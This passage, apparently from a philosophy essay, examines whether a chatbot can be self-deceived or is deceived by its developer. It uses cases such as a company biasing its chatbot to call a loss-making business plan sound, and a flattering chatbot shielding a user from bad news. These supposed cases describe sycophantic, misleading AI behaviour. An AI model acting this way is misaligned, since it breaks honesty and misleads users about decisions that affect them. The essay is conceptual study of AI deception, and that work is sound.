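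Even if its model counted as a member, a laboratory would be deceiving itself about the model, not about the user's plan. The user is outside the group, so the user's false belief would need a separate explanation.

### A bias that someone else started

Nina told her friend that he sang beautifully, although she did not believe it. Suppose he now refuses to listen to recordings of himself and blames bad reviews on envy. Nina deceived him at first, but he has since begun to deceive himself, and her intention does not excuse how he treats the reviews.

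According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if other people's influence is the only or main cause of a person's false belief, they have deceived that person, perhaps unwittingly. The person is self-deceived only if their own motives distort how they form the belief. Roy Dings adds that self-deception is social only if other people are a means to it, so that the person would not be self-deceived without them.

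A developer could take Nina's role. Suppose our company trains its chatbot to look for the best in every plan, and our user uploads the accounts. The chatbot treats each loss as an investment, ignores the cost of serving each customer and concludes that the plan is sound. This time its internal states match its conclusion. The company introduced the bias, but the chatbot's own handling of the accounts produced the false belief.

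This meets two of Mele's conditions for self-deception, because the belief is false and the evidence favours the opposite. Mele also requires the bias to be motivated, which is less clear here. Griffioen distinguishes "hot" biases, which come from desires or other strong motives, from "cold" ones, which are bad habits of reasoning, such as paying too much attention to vivid evidence. A chatbot that reads every plan generously out of habit has a cold bias, which does not meet Mele's requirement. If it reads accounts generously only when the truth would disappoint the owner, its bias looks more like a hot one.

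Researchers could test this by giving the model the same accounts with and without a hopeful owner, and using a truth probe to see whether it represents the plan differently. A difference would not be conclusive, because the model might be treating the owner's confidence as evidence. Smith and colleagues also point out that changing the context easily changes what a model believes or leads it to play a role. Mele's later conditions, such as consciously seeing a significant chance of being wrong, would be even harder to check.

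Our user may be a more plausible example of self-deception than the chatbot. Suppose a bank has rejected the plan, and the user turns to a chatbot known for encouragement. Dings describes people who respond to threatening evidence by surrounding themselves with others who share their view, and a flattering chatbot can provide the same protection. Griffioen suggests that when someone has "allowed himself to be taken in", he has often tricked himself into believing that the deceiver is trustworthy. In that case, the user has deceived themselves about the chatbot, but the company has still deceived them about the plan, and Premise 5 remains true of the company's deception.

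### Does the developer's intention rule out self-deception?

The four arrangements give different verdicts:

| Arrangement | Who holds the truth | Who intends the falsehood | Who believes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer misleads users through the model | The model | The developer | The user | Deception of the user |
| The developer trains a false belief into the model | The developer | The developer | The model and the user | Deception of both, if the model has beliefs |
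| The laboratory and the model form one agent | Part of the group | The group, or nobody on a deflationary account | The group as a whole | Group self-deception, if the model is a member |
| The developer starts a bias that the model maintains | Perhaps nobody, though the model has the evidence | Perhaps the developer, perhaps also the model | The model and the user | Self-deception on a deflationary account if the bias is motivated, and on an intentionalist one if the model intends it |

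On a deflationary account, self-deception needs no intention, so a developer's intention to deceive cannot rule it out. It would be ruled out if training had planted the false belief directly, with no role for any motivated bias of the model's own, but this could happen without anyone intending to deceive. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Sam mishears the weather forecast and tells Joan that it will be sunny. Joan believes him, and she has not deceived herself, even though Sam did not mean to mislead her. Likewise, a model that picks up a false belief from honest mistakes in its training text has not deceived itself.

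On an intentionalist account, the intention must be the self-deceiver's own. If the model has no such intention, it has not deceived itself, but this already follows from premise 2 without any premise about the developer. If the model does have one, the developer may have one too, just as two people can intend the same falsehood. So "the developer intended it" does not imply "it is not self-deception" on either account.

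Showing that a model intended to deceive itself would be very difficult. Wu and colleagues asked models whether one person could contact another under a set of rules, and when the models made more mistakes of one kind than of another, took this as a sign of a hidden aim. Shkolnikov objects that systematic errors do not show that a model was trying to mislead anyone. To establish self-deception, researchers would have to show that the model chose what to write, or which evidence to ignore, because of what it would then come to believe.
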